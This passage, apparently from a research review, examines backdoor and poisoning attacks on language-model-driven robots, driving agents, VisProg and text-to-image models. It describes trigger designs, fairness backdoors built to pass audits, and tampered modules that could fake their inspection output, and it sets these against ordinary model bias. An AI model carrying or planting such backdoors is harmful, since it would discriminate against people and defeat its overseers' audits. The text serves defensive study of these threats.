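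Jiao and colleagues ran one of their tests as a closed loop, in which an agent's actions change its surroundings and it has to continue from there. They used VirtualHome, a household simulator, and counted the attack as successful if a knife ended up on the bed. The word and knowledge versions of the attack succeeded in every trial, and the scene version succeeded in 85%. In one demonstration, someone asks the robot to wash the dishes and it also leaves a knife on the bed. The knife could then injure someone after the robot had left the room.

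In this test, any task that took the robot into the kitchen triggered the backdoor. Six of the ten standard test tasks did so, so an owner would probably discover the backdoor on the first day. To measure the robot's normal performance, the researchers had to create a separate set of 19 tasks without a kitchen, and the resulting score can't be compared with those of the other versions.

Better closed-loop evidence on driving comes from models that do not use language. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, attacked driving agents that learn from recorded trips and rewards. The agent sets the steering and throttle, and the MetaDrive simulator moves the car accordingly. The trigger is the movement of other cars, such as two vehicles overtaking at the same time, which makes the agent swerve left or brake suddenly.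 The attackers' cars can drive without obvious aggression and avoid the crash.

With 10% of the training data poisoned, the agents failed to reach their destination safely in 56% to 100% of runs when the trigger made them swerve. Without the trigger, the same agents failed in 0% to 34% of runs. Agents with no backdoor failed in 0% to 23%, so the attack did not cause some of the failures on the harder routes. Each figure comes from 100 runs.

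At first, similar manoeuvres also set off the backdoor. For instance, the agent might still swerve when only one car overtook instead of two. The researchers added training examples in which it responded correctly to these similar manoeuvres, which cut the failure rate from between 78% and 100% to 13% or less. However, two cars can overtake a slower one together by chance on a busy motorway, so a trigger like this might cause crashes that nobody planned or expose the backdoor during ordinary road tests.

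These trials resemble a real crash more closely than BALD's text decisions, because a wrong turn has consequences in the simulator. But they still leave out much of the difficulty of real driving. MetaDrive gave the agent processed information about its surroundings, so the agent did not have to recognise other cars from raw sensor data.

*BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) attacked a model that predicts the next few video frames, which a second model uses to plan the car's path. When an oncoming delivery rider in particular clothing appeared, the first model predicted an empty road and the second planned to continue. Both errors occurred together in 86.2% of trigger scenes, compared with 12.5% for a clean model. In one caption, the researchers write that the planned path results in a collision, but they state elsewhere that they did not measure closed-loop collisions. In a moving car,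 the system would keep making new predictions as the rider came closer, and it might or might not correct itself in time.

*BadDreamer* also shows that a backdoor can respond to more than its intended visual trigger. A rider in different clothing caused the same pair of errors in 24.6% of cases, and a bicycle in the trigger colour did so in 31.4%. In traffic, this could endanger many more cyclists than the attacker intended.

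### Why poisoned examples worked in one study and not the other

BadChain's low success rates seem to contradict the results of Liu and colleagues, whose attack also relied on poisoned in-context examples but had an average success rate above 80% in each simulated task. Jiao and colleagues attribute BadChain's weak results to fine-tuning, which they say makes models much more robust to this kind of attack. Liu and colleagues did not fine-tune their target models.

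The explanation is plausible, since a model adjusted thousands of times towards the right driving decision might ignore a few odd examples in its prompt. But the two studies differ in other ways that could explain much of the gap.

BadChain had to make a model argue for a wrong decision, such as choosing the more dangerous lane. In the contextual attack, the model only had to add a call to a function with a harmless-sounding name, and the attacker's code then caused the harmful behavior. Copying a pattern from an example is probably easier for a language model than abandoning a correct answer.

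The attackers also put different amounts of work into their examples. Without repeated refinement, Liu and colleagues' attack succeeded only 20.6% of the time in the image-reasoning task, well within BadChain's range on the driving models. Fine-tuning cannot explain that low rate, since the target was an ordinary GPT-3.5.

Both teams used VirtualHome, so their results can be compared more closely. BadChain succeeded there in 20% of trials on a fine-tuned model, while the contextual attack succeeded in 82.5% on a model without fine-tuning. However, the three older methods that Liu and colleagues tried on that same model had success rates of 5%, 62.5% and 70%, so the choice of method can change the result by as much as the gap between the two studies.

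Settling the question would require running both BadChain and the contextual attack on the driving models before and after fine-tuning. Neither paper reports this experiment. Jiao and colleagues instead compare their results with BadChain's much higher average on general reasoning problems, so both the task and the training differ.

For now, fine-tuning looks like a partial protection at best. Developers may make poisoned prompts less effective by training a clean model on trusted data, but a downloaded driving model that someone else has fine-tuned may contain a word trigger that works every time.

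### Attempts to stop the crashes

Filtering out unusual words helped only against the word trigger. Jiao and colleagues used ONION, the tool that largely failed against the contextual attack, to remove the most suspicious words from each nuScenes description before GPT-3.5 made its decision. Removing one word had no effect on attack success. Removing ten cut the word trigger's success rate from 100% to 24%, but normal accuracy fell from 74% to 64% and each decision took almost eight times as long. The same filter only lowered the scene trigger's success rate from 78% to 76%, because the description of an object in the road contains no unusual word to remove.

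Adding random words to the training data did not help against the word trigger on HighwayEnv. Further training on a small set of clean examples reduced attack success from 100% to 58%, which is still far too high for a car. Training the model to answer correctly when the trigger phrase appeared removed the backdoor completely, but a developer can do this only after discovering the phrase.

With the knowledge trigger, two additional clean examples were enough to make PaLM2 decide correctly most of the time, but GPT-3.5 still did what the attacker intended in almost every case, even with ten.

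Chen and colleagues tried smoothing the recorded paths in the training data, so that unusual movements would have less influence on the driving agent. When the attacker's goal was sudden braking, smoothing cut the failure rate from 100% to between 21% and 31%, but it made no difference when the goal was a sudden left turn. Developers who tested the defence only on braking would overestimate how well it protects the agent.

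All these methods are meant to remove the trigger or weaken its effect on the model. The driving-risk monitor that Liu and colleagues tested on the JetBot instead checks for an approaching accident, so it requires no knowledge of the trigger, or even of whether there is a backdoor.

The monitor cut the number of crashes in 20 tests from 19 to 5. This is the most encouraging result for the physical cars, but the 95% interval for the remaining crash risk is 11% to 47%. The monitor also lowered normal performance by 10 points on a car that already failed many of its ordinary runs.

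The JetBot's low speed made monitoring easier. At 50 km/h, a car needs about 14 metres to stop under hard braking, plus another 14 for every second the monitor takes to react. Liu and colleagues also warn that an attacker might tamper with the monitor itself. In their attack, the attacker can install new functions on the car, so the monitor would need to run on separate hardware that those functions cannot change.

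## A visual program that picks out only white people

A backdoor in a visual program can change how people appear in a picture. In their test of biased content, Liu and colleagues altered one function of an image-editing system so that, when asked to highlight the important people in a photograph, it coloured only the white people. The attack succeeded on 8 of 10 test images. The researchers do not report how the unaltered system treated the same images, so it is hard to tell how much of this result the tampering caused.

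### One request, step by step

*Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) introduced the image-editing system, VisProg. In the original version, the language model GPT-3 writes the programs, and each line calls one of 20 modules. Some modules are trained vision models, and others do ordinary image processing or arithmetic.

For a request like "colour the important people", the program has three main steps. The first divides the picture into regions and labels each one, for example as a person or a car. The second, called Select, keeps only some of these regions. The third leaves the chosen regions in colour and turns the rest grey. Each step stores its result under a name, and the next step takes that result as input.

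GPT-3 writes the whole program without seeing the picture, so it cannot decide who in the picture is important. It only copies the user's description into the Select step as a search query.

Select then passes the query to CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. It keeps the region with the highest score:

r* = argmax s(r, q), taken over all regions r in R

Here R is the set of regions, q is the query and s(r, q) is CLIP's score for region r. If the query contains several phrases separated by commas, Select keeps one region for each.

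A photograph of strangers usually doesn't show who is important. CLIP's score can only reflect what its training data associated with words like "important", which might be a suit, a place in the middle of the group or a skin colour. The social judgement therefore happens in the Select step, which outputs only a region of the picture. The colouring step receives no reasons for the choice and would colour a randomly picked region in the same way.

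Other edits also depend on Select. For example, Gupta and Kembhavi use it to choose whose face to cover with an emoji to protect that person's privacy. An attacker who changes Select can therefore affect many kinds of request at once.

### Ten images and no control

In the biased-content trial, Liu and colleagues rewrote Select so that it treated only white people as important and ignored Black people. In their printed example, the program colours only a white man. They say the aim of such an attack is to produce offensive and discriminatory results. It directly harms the Black people whom the program does not highlight. They do not claim that the trial shows any wider harm.

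The 95% Wilson interval for 8 successes in 10 is 49% to 94%, the same as for the full-size vehicle. Liu and colleagues say they used both image editing and a task in which VisProg labels people and objects, but they report only the combined figure. They do not explain how the altered function distinguished white people from Black people, how many of each the images contained, or who judged the results.

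The lack of a control is a bigger problem than the small sample. The standard version of Select keeps only one region per phrase, so even an untampered program may colour just one person in a group. Suppose every test image showed one white and one Black person, and Select chose between them at random. It would colour only the white person half the time. The chance of that happening in at least 8 of 10 images is

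[C(10, 8) + C(10, 9) + C(10, 10)] / 2¹⁰ = 56 / 1,024

or about 5.5%. A result this strong would therefore turn up by luck about once in 18 such trials. With the correction used for the JetBot's collisions, the tampering itself would have worked in 60% of images, not 80%.

The true share would be lower still if CLIP already tended to link importance with white people. Image models can have such biases without being attacked. In *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025), adding a short phrase about concentration to a prompt for a picture of a scientist raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. Running the original version of Select on the same ten images would have shown within a few minutes whether CLIP had this tendency.

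Even so, such an attack is almost certainly possible, because someone who can rewrite Select can make it choose people by any feature that software can recognise. The 80% figure probably depends mostly on how well the altered function recognised that feature, and a better classifier might raise it.

It is less clear that the trial involved a working backdoor, because Liu and colleagues do not report what the altered Select did without the trigger. If it chose only white people on every request, it was just a tampered function, and users would have had many more chances to notice.

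Poisoned examples also seem unnecessary here, because image-editing programs call Select anyway. But anyone who compares the altered function with the official version will find the change.

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on ordinary targets in all four of VisProg's standard tasks, and these results are more informative. The attack succeeded on the two question-answering tasks if the program gave the attacker's fixed answer, and on the other two if the program applied the edit or the label to the trigger object. All figures are percentages.

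| Task | Attack success rate | False activation | Accuracy after poisoning | Accuracy listed for no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a statement about two images | 90.5 | 9.5 | 61.9 | 62.4 |
| Answering a question about one image | 86.6 | 7.1 | 48.8 | 50.5 |
| Editing an image | 87.0 | 10.9 | 63.0 | 66.4 |
| Labelling people and objects | 92.5 | 9.4 | 76.8 | 77.6 |

The small differences between the last two columns may not be a valid measure of how poisoning affected normal performance. All four no-attack figures match, to the decimal, the best results that Gupta and Kembhavi published. Those results came from GPT-3, but Liu and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 and assembled their own images for the last two tasks. They probably copied the earlier figures without measuring an unpoisoned GPT-3.5, in which case we don't know how much the attack reduced accuracy.

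The choice of trigger object made little difference. On the two-image task, the attack succeeded in 84.8% and 86.7% of trials with two other kinds of object. When the researchers planted a backdoor for one kind of object and tested it with five different pictures of that object, the average success rate was 86.9%. Blocking one known trigger image would therefore not reliably stop the attack.

These tests show that the planted function usually runs when the attacker wants it to. The ten images are the only evidence of how accurately a biased rule would then sort people by race.

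### What reviewers could see

Gupta and Kembhavi present VisProg as easy to check, because a user can read the program and see the result of each step. To test how much reading the program helps, Liu and colleagues gave five Python developers, each with three to five years of experience, 20 requests and the program that the poisoned model had written for each request. All 20 programs contained the backdoor, but the developers flagged none of them, because the logic was correct and the harmful code was inside a function that they could not open.

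When the researchers opened all the code, the developers detected 13 of the 20 programs (65%, with a 95% interval of 43% to 82%), in an average of 15.4 minutes each. The paper mentions no clean programs in the audit, so we can't tell how often the developers would have raised a false alarm.

Liu and colleagues call this kind of full access "often unpractical". But the harmful code is in the module, which stays the same from one program to the next, so a reviewer needs to read it only once per update, rather than spend 15 minutes checking every edit that takes three seconds. At about 15 minutes for each of VisProg's 20 modules, a full review would take roughly five hours. That is practical for a company that sells such a system, but a customer may not be able to get the code, and a reviewer may still miss a third of the problems.

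The automatic tools did much worse than the developers with full access. A scanner that looks for backdoors in Python code flagged only one of 20 programs. The word filter ONION found only 10% of the poisoned requests, and adding clean examples to the prompt weakened the attack only slightly.

The researchers also tried a tool that picks the most relevant examples for each request, hoping it would leave out the poisoned ones. Poisoned examples still made up 42% of its choices, and the attack succeeded 87.6% of the time.

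All of these tests used the two-image task, in which the poisoned programs called an extra function. But a program that calls the altered Select can be identical to one that calls the original, so reviewing the program alone would not reveal the attack. Cleaning up the prompt would not help either, because the attack would not need poisoned examples.

Checking the result of each step is more promising. VisProg can produce a page showing each step's input and output, so a user could see that Select had kept only the white man. However, each module generates its own part of this page, so an attacker who rewrites Select could also rewrite its summary, for instance to show plausible scores.

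A user who saw one odd selection would have good reason to treat it as an ordinary mistake. In Gupta and Kembhavi's own tests, VisProg carried out 59.8% of editing requests correctly, or 66.4% after people had reworded the requests, and Select was a major source of the errors.

Testing Select on many pictures can reveal discrimination. If it had no preference between one white and one Black person, it would choose the white person every time in only about one in 1,000 sets of ten pictures. A test with a few dozen balanced photographs would therefore expose a rule that was always active, but it would miss a backdoor unless the photographs or requests happened to contain the trigger. More recent attacks on fairness exploit this weakness.

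### Backdoors that pass a fairness test

A common way to test a model for discrimination is to compare its accuracy on two groups:

gap = |accuracy on group A − accuracy on group B|

A fairness backdoor keeps this gap small on ordinary inputs and makes it large when the trigger is present, so the model looks fair to an auditor who does not know the trigger.

Xue, Lou and Zheng (2024), in *BadFair*, built such backdoors into models that classify text. One test used a filter for toxic online comments and targeted comments about Jewish people. The attacker tampers with part of the training data and does not need access to the model. In the main comparison on this task, the researchers poisoned 15% of the data.

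Xue and colleagues needed several attempts to make the backdoor treat groups differently. They first tried an ordinary backdoor, which trained the filter to pass any toxic comment containing the trigger. It worked for 98.1% of comments about Jewish people and 97.9% of the others, so it did not discriminate. Planting the trigger only in comments about Jewish people hardly changed this, because the model learned to react to the trigger regardless of the group.

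The researchers then added the same trigger to comments about the other group but left their labels correct. This taught the model that the trigger matters only for the target group. The success rate fell to 24.4% for the other group, but it also fell to 79.5% for the target group. Searching for more effective trigger words brought the target group's rate back up to 91.1% and lowered the other group's to 21.8%.

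Without the trigger, the poisoned filter was 88.4% accurate, with a gap of 3.2 points between groups. A clean filter was 89.3% accurate, with a gap of 2.7 points. An ordinary fairness test would almost certainly miss the difference. With the trigger, the poisoned filter's gap grew to 45.5 points.

Xue and colleagues say that in this case toxic comments about Jewish people would get past a filter, and that an attacker might use this to manipulate public opinion. They also say a fairness attack could deepen inequality in hiring, healthcare and law enforcement, but they did not test any systems from these areas. Another of their experiments made a model classify sentences about women as negative. A third made a model classify news about Asia as sport, which would annoy readers more than it would harm anyone.

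An attacker on a comment site may not need this extra selectivity, because the people who write the toxic comments also insert the trigger. With an ordinary backdoor, they could insert the trigger only in comments about Jewish people, and the attack would succeed slightly more often.

A group-specific backdoor is harder to find than an ordinary one. Xue and colleagues ran two detection tools on 50 clean and 50 backdoored models for each kind of attack. The tools found between 45 and 50 of the models with ordinary backdoors, but one found 6 of those with BadFair and the other found 9. When the researchers changed one tool to search for a trigger in each group separately, it classified 70% of 20 models correctly. A defender who uses this method has to guess which groups the attacker targeted.

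### A biased answer that survives retraining

Organisations that download a model often train it further on their own data, which tends to weaken a backdoor. In *Anchoring Bias*, Luo and Shu (2026) designed a fairness backdoor to survive this further training. The attacker trains a multimodal model and publishes it for others to download. The model answers questions about images directly, without writing a program, so there is no selection step for a reviewer to inspect.

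In the main experiment, the model identified skin lesions from photographs. The attack was meant to make it answer "melanoma", a dangerous skin cancer, whenever the patient was a woman and the trigger was present. The attacker plants the backdoor by training the model to minimise a sum of errors. Three of them specify what it should answer:

−E_all[log P(a | x)] − E_men[log P(a | τ(x))] − E_women[log P(a* | τ(x))]

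Here x is the image and question, a is the correct answer, τ(x) is the same input with the trigger added, and a* is the attacker's answer. The first term keeps the model accurate on ordinary inputs, the second keeps it accurate for men even with the trigger, and the third trains it to give the wrong answer for women.

Luo and Shu added two techniques to make the backdoor last. The first adds three terms to this sum that act on the model's internal representation of each image. When the trigger is present, training keeps the representations of men's images almost unchanged but pushes those of women's images away from their normal position and into a tight cluster. Later training tends to move the whole cluster together, so the model continues to treat these images alike.

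In the second technique, the attacker simulates a future user's training with clean data similar to what that user might have, adjusts the trigger to work on the changed model, and repeats the process. The attacker then uses this hardened trigger to plant the final backdoor.

The table shows the accuracy of one model, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, when the attacker released it and after two updates with LoRA, a common method that trains only a small set of added weights.

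| Stage and input | Women | Men | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release, with the trigger | 11.3% | 60.5% | 49.2 |
| After two updates, with the trigger | 62.3% | 93.2% | 30.9 |
| After two updates, without the trigger | 96.1% | 95.5% | 0.6 |

For comparison, Luo and Shu adapted TrojFair, an earlier fairness backdoor for image classifiers. After the same two updates, TrojFair's gap fell from 64.3 points to 8.8, while BadFair's fell from 55.7 to 6.4.

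A woman with another kind of lesion could therefore be falsely diagnosed with melanoma, even while the clinic's accuracy checks showed equal results for both sexes. Luo and Shu argue that this kind of fault could go unnoticed through many updates while the harm accumulates. They tested the attack only on public image collections, not in clinics.

The attack would be difficult to use in a real clinic. The trigger is a pattern spread over the whole image plus text added to the question, so the attacker must alter both when the clinic uses the model. The pattern can change each pixel by up to 48 of 255 brightness levels, which a doctor might well notice.

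The backdoor may also be easier to detect before the first update. At release, the model's accuracy differed by 8.4 points between women and men even without the trigger. But Luo and Shu report no results for a model without a backdoor, so it isn't clear whether the attack caused this difference or the images of one sex were harder to classify.

The effect was weaker on skin images from a different group of patients, where the gap averaged over three update methods was at most 12.4 points. On chest X-rays, where men were the target, the gap was 14.4 points after two LoRA updates, but the model's overall accuracy without the trigger was only 56.4%, which is too low to rely on for diagnosis.

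Standard defences helped only partly. Removing 30% of the model's least useful internal units cut the gap from 14.6 to 5.7 points in one test. With a method that filters suspicious training examples, the gap still grew from 7.7 to 16.1 points over later updates.

Developers sometimes mix old training data into an update so that the model does not forget what it learned earlier. With this method, the gap reached 71.3 points. Luo and Shu conclude that mixing in old data strengthens the backdoor, because the backdoor is part of that earlier learning. The explanation makes sense, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In the same comparison, Luo and Shu report gaps of 58% to 69% for the other update methods, but their main results for the same model and images show gaps of about 28 to 33 points.

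### Planted stereotypes in generated pictures

VisProg's tampered selection step affects people already in a photograph, while backdoors in text-to-image models can determine what kind of person appears in a generated image. *FameBias* (2024) credits Naseh and colleagues as the first to study this threat. They trained Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, to show a malicious bias when a prompt contained certain words.

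*AutoDebias* (2025) describes one such method, Backdooring Bias. The attacker creates pictures that all show the same feature, with captions that contain a particular pair of ordinary words but never mention the feature. After training on these examples, the model adds the feature whenever both words appear in a prompt. The feature can be demographic, such as gender or race, or commercial, such as a brand of T-shirt. The pictures otherwise match the prompt, and the planted bias resists standard methods for removing bias.

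A single picture like this does little harm, and a user would probably not notice anything wrong. *AutoDebias* used the method to create biased models for testing its own remedy, so the paper is not evidence that anyone has planted such a bias in a public model.

*Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes an attack that works across many prompts. The attacker shifts the prompt's numerical representation without changing the user's words or retraining the image model. The paper's example images include cultural, religious and gender biases, but its main case study concerns emotional tone. The paper warns that such a bias could shape users' views over time and reinforce existing divisions. This is plausible for a widely used generator, but proving it would require studying the people who view the images.

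An attacker may not have to plant a bias. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) presents an attack that exploits demographic biases already present in a finished model and needs no access to its training data or weights. Checking the model for tampering would not stop this attack.

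## Discrimination by robots that nobody has tampered with

A robot can treat people unequally without any attacker, because its models learn associations between words and people's appearance from pictures and text on the internet. An investigator needs to know how the same robot behaves without a backdoor before blaming one for its discrimination. Researchers have measured this bias in a simulated robot arm and in language models that could control robots, though mostly with models that are now old.

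### A robot arm that sorts faces

*Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (Hundt, Agnew and colleagues, 2022) tested CLIPort, a published method for controlling a robot arm. CLIPort relies partly on CLIP, which also scores image regions in VisProg's selection step. In the simulation, the arm received an overhead picture of a table and a command to pack a particular block into a brown box.

The researchers covered the blocks with photographs of faces, using 597 from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had classified themselves by race and sex. In each of the 1.3 million trials, two blocks showing people from different groups started in random positions, and the arm could make up to three moves. The 62 commands followed the pattern of "pack the doctor block in the brown box", with words for jobs, religions, races, colours and moral qualities, as well as slurs.

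A photograph of a stranger doesn't show whether that person is a doctor or a criminal, so most of these commands have no correct answer. CLIPort packed some groups more often than others, whereas an arm that chose at random would pack every group equally often over many trials. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the arm packed a block from each group, averaged over all commands.

| | Women | Men |
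|---|---|---|
| White | 44.5 | 49.0 |
| Asian | 43.5 | 49.1 |
| Latina or Latino | 40.8 | 48.6 |
| Black | 37.5 | 46.5 |

The arm packed Black women's blocks almost a quarter less often than white men's. Of the 28 pairwise comparisons between groups, 27 were statistically significant, and the exception was white men against Asian men. However, with this many trials, even the gap of about half a point between Latino and Asian men was significant. Each of those two groups had only 52 photographs, so a gap that small could come from the particular faces. The much larger gaps between women and men are harder to explain that way.

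Some differences depended on the command. To separate these from the general pattern, Hundt and colleagues divided each group's rate by the rate for white men under the same command, and compared the result with the neutral word "person":

change = p(group, word) / p(white men, word) − p(group, "person") / p(white men, "person")

Here p(group, word) is the share of trials in which the arm packed that group's block when the command contained the word. The arm chose Black men about 10% more often for "criminal" than for "person", and Latino men about 10% more often for "janitor". It chose women of every group less often for "doctor", and Black and Latina women more often for "homemaker".

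The measure shows how a group's position shifts relative to white men, not how often the arm picked someone as a "criminal". Black men started from a lower rate than white men, so an extra 10% may mean that the arm picked them as "criminal" only slightly more often. The general gap and the stereotypes can also hurt people in opposite ways. If the box holds goods for dispatch, people are harmed by being left on the table, but if the command is to pack the criminal, they are harmed by being chosen.

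The simulation harmed no one, but Hundt and colleagues give two examples of what similar behaviour could do in the real world. A toy robot asked for the doctor doll might regularly pass over the one that a child sees as a Black woman. A warehouse might charge extra to handle products by hand if its robots fail to recognise the Black women pictured on the packaging. Both examples are plausible. The researchers tested one complete system, so the results don't show how much of the bias came from CLIP rather than the rest of CLIPort.

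### What a robot that declined would do

Hundt and colleagues argue that a robot told to "pack the criminal block" should do nothing, because judging character from a face is physiognomy, a pseudoscience. They counted a trial as a refusal if the arm packed neither block. By this measure, CLIPort refused in 33% of trials, and an arm with its emergency stop engaged would refuse in all of them.

The 33% figure overstates the arm's ability to tell proper requests from improper ones. CLIPort had no way of recognising an improper request, so it presumably just failed to complete a move in those trials. The comparison also ignores the fact that an arm that never moves is useless for legitimate work. Still, it shows that a robot can score well on ordinary packing tasks and do worse than a switched-off machine on requests it should not carry out.

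The researchers suggest that a robot could stop, explain that the instruction requires physiognomy, and send the user to a short training module. After completing it, the user could operate the robot again, but only for other tasks. In 2022, the researchers knew of no method that could do this.

### When the prompt describes the person

A language model can discriminate without seeing a face if its prompt describes the person. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested this with GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, a small open model. They followed SayCan, a method in which the robot has a fixed list of possible actions and takes the one that the language model considers the most likely continuation of the prompt:

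l* = argmax p(l | i), taken over all actions l in the list

Here i is the prompt and p(l | i) is the probability the model gives to l, the action's description. In one prompt, the robot had to choose whether to stand close to a person, at a moderate distance or far away. The researchers changed only the person's description, using terms for gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability and age.

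Nine prompts asked the model to make a judgement about one person. The table shows some of the unfavourable results.

| Decision | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's facial expression | Sadness towards Palestinian, blind, mute and paralysed people and amputees | Disgust towards Iraqi, Christian, Muslim and Jewish people; fear towards Arab people |
| Distance the person would prefer | Far for autistic people | Far for atheist and Jewish people |
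| Trust in shared factory work | Low for "gypsy", blind, mute and paralysed people | Low for Black people, among others |
| Security risk | High for Iraqi people, with a probability of about 50% | High for Palestinian, Muslim and Middle Eastern people, with a probability of at least 70% |
| Rescue priority | Low for white and able-bodied people, among others | Low for white and able-bodied people, among others |

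In the rescue task, both models gave low priority to groups with more social power, contrary to the usual pattern. Azeem and colleagues consider this mostly positive, because disasters tend to harm excluded groups more. But a rescue robot that gave someone low priority for being white would still be discriminating.

Another seven prompts made the model choose between two people. The researchers averaged the results over both orders of mention to cancel any advantage from being named first. When the robot needed help carrying a heavy box, GPT-3.5 almost always chose a non-disabled person over a disabled one, with an average difference in probability of 98 percentage points, whatever the disability. The difference was 67 points for cooking dinner, which many disabled people do every day. The model favoured women over men by 42 points for laundry, but favoured men by 14 points for serving coffee.

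Mistral 7B spread its probabilities more evenly than GPT-3.5, but a robot that always takes the most likely action can still discriminate, because small differences in probability can decide what it does. In the trust test, Mistral gave "low" a probability of about 35% for almost everyone. With three options, that may or may not be enough to rank first. "Low" ranked first for Black people and for several nationalities, mostly from the global south, so a robot using this method would assign them low trust every time.

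These tests are evidence only about what a language model would tell a robot to do, because they involved no robot, camera or real person. They also assume that the robot's software includes a person's religion or disability in the prompt. Azeem and colleagues point out that some human–robot interaction systems already use personal characteristics deliberately, and that others could detect them in conversation. A manufacturer could prevent much of this discrimination by leaving such details out of the prompt, although a robot helping a disabled person may need information about the disability.

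A fixed list of actions also prevents a robot from refusing a question, unless its designers add an option to decline. If asked to rate a Muslim person's security risk as low, medium or high, a chatbot might object, but a robot that only compares the probabilities of the three ratings will pick one.

Even with that option, the models available at the time would not have declined reliably. In a separate test, Azeem and colleagues gave four chatbots from December 2023 a list of 31 harmful tasks and asked whether each was acceptable. Microsoft's Copilot accepted one, Google's Gemini three, ChatGPT eight and HuggingChat ten. All four judged it acceptable to take away people's mobility aids, such as wheelchairs, without permission. The researchers ran each prompt only once per condition, so the ranking is less certain than the finding that every chatbot accepted at least one harmful task.

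The study appeared in the *International Journal of Social Robotics* in 2025. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) announced its publication and called for independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine. By referring to robots, the headline goes further than the 2024 tests, which measured only text.

### Newer models

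More recent evidence suggests that bias persists in models that process images, but researchers have rarely tested for it in robots. In *Ask Me Again Differently*, Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) asked five vision-language models questions about pictures of people and measured bias by gender, race, age and skin tone. The least biased model scored 98, where 0 would mean no bias. *FairLens* (2026) introduces a test for high-stakes settings that covers, among other things, whether models link a person's appearance with suspicion or criminality. The test distinguishes models that are only inaccurate from those whose answers vary with gender, race or age.

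The closest test on embodied agents measured bias related to the colour of objects. *RoboView-Bias* (2025) examined three agents and found the strongest colour bias in MOKA, a system in which a vision-language model plans what a robot arm should do. The planner sometimes mentioned the colour of a block and sometimes left it out when describing the same block, and the perception stage then added its own bias. Biases about people could compound in the same way, but this experiment did not test that.

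*Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models* (Weiner and Korpan, 2026) tested Gemini Robotics-ER, a model specialised for robots, on real interactions between people and robots. It did better than GPT-4o-mini at detecting a robot's errors or competence, but worse than general-purpose models on detailed social judgements. The models came from different families, so specialisation may not explain these differences. The study did not compare demographic groups, but it gives no reason to expect a model built for robots to judge people better.

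No one seems to have run a comparable test of bias against people in a VLA yet. It would be harder to run than the prompt tests, because a VLA outputs movements without labelling anyone as untrustworthy or dangerous. Researchers would have to measure whom the robot serves first, how close it comes to different people and how fast it moves around them. Until someone does this, we don't know how much the results from CLIPort and GPT-3.5 apply to the robots companies are building now.

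### Telling a planted bias from an ordinary one

Ordinary bias gives an attacker cover. Suppose a security robot stops a Muslim visitor for no good reason. The victim, the operator and the manufacturer may all assume that the model learned a stereotype, and they will usually be right. The chance that someone tampered with the robot is

P(tampered | bias) = t·b₁ / [t·b₁ + (1 − t)·b₀]

where t is the share of robots with a planted bias, and b₁ and b₀ are the chances that a tampered and an untampered robot would behave this way in the situation. For illustration, let one robot in a thousand be tampered with, and set b₁ at 90% and b₀ at 10%. The probability of tampering is then about 0.9%, so a single incident would hardly justify an expensive investigation.

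Replaying the scene with and without a suspected trigger would give better evidence. If the robot stops the visitor only when a certain object is on the desk, an attack becomes much more likely. But ordinary biases can also depend on small details. GPT-3.5 gave at least an 80% probability that a "gypsy" person's room would be dirty, but did not predict this for a Romani person, although the two words can refer to the same people. An investigator could easily mistake such a word for a planted trigger. Malik and colleagues likewise found that bias tests need several wordings of each question.

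The models' predictions are just as erratic when characteristics are combined. GPT-3.5 predicted a dirty room for a white man with ADHD but not for a Black man with ADHD, while Mistral 7B rated a Black autistic man's room as more likely to be dirty than a white autistic man's. Strange or inconsistent discrimination is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

Comparing the robot with an earlier version may not show whether someone tampered with it either. *Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"* (2025) found that bias fluctuates between the internal layers of vision-language models, and that slightly adjusting one component can shift a model's overall bias. An ordinary update could conceivably make a robot more biased, just as a malicious one could.

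The strongest proof of tampering would be direct evidence, such as a poisoned example in the prompt or a function that differs from the official version. If the attacker trained and published the whole model, there may be no clean copy to compare it with. Investigators would then need to find the trigger or records of the training.

The direction of the bias could also suggest tampering. An attacker who exaggerates a common stereotype will be hard to detect, but one who reverses the model's usual pattern may stand out. For example, GPT-3.5 tended to give low rescue priority to white people. If a robot running on the same model suddenly gave low priority to Black people instead, anyone who had measured its normal behaviour would have reason to look for a cause. This would work only if manufacturers published or kept such measurements.

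Divided responsibility makes an investigation less likely. Azeem and colleagues cite research by Widder and Nafus, who found that developers at each stage of the AI supply chain tend to treat fairness as someone else's problem. The model's developer and the robot's manufacturer may blame each other without checking for an attack. Hundt and colleagues also warn that robots could give people who abuse them from a distance "a shield of deniability and anonymity". A manufacturer could also take advantage of the uncertainty by blaming an unknown hacker for a bias that it failed to test for.

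### Control against scale

An attacker can choose who is discriminated against, when and where. CLIPort's bias put Black women at a disadvantage on average, but it did not reliably exclude any particular woman at a particular moment. A backdoor could leave a security robot's behaviour unchanged for months and then make it stop one person on the day of a job interview. The attacker also isn't limited to the stereotypes a model has learned. For example, people have hijacked household robots and made them shout racial slurs.

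The main counter-argument is that ordinary bias does more harm in total because it is present in every copy of a model. Hundt and colleagues warn that the harm will grow as these methods spread to more robots. Similarly, Weiner and Korpan argue that when a team of robots shares one model, the same error in judging people could affect many decisions at once.

Suppose 10,000 robots each choose between people 1,000 times a year. If ordinary bias changes one choice in twenty, it affects 500,000 choices a year. If ten of the robots carry a backdoor, each encounters the trigger twice a year, and the backdoor works 90% of the time, it affects 18 choices a year.

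If the attacker poisons the model that all the robots share, every copy has the backdoor as well as the ordinary bias. With the same rare trigger, the backdoor would affect 18,000 choices, still less than 4% of the number affected by the ordinary bias. To match that number, the trigger would have to appear in about one choice in eighteen, which would make it much easier for testers to find.

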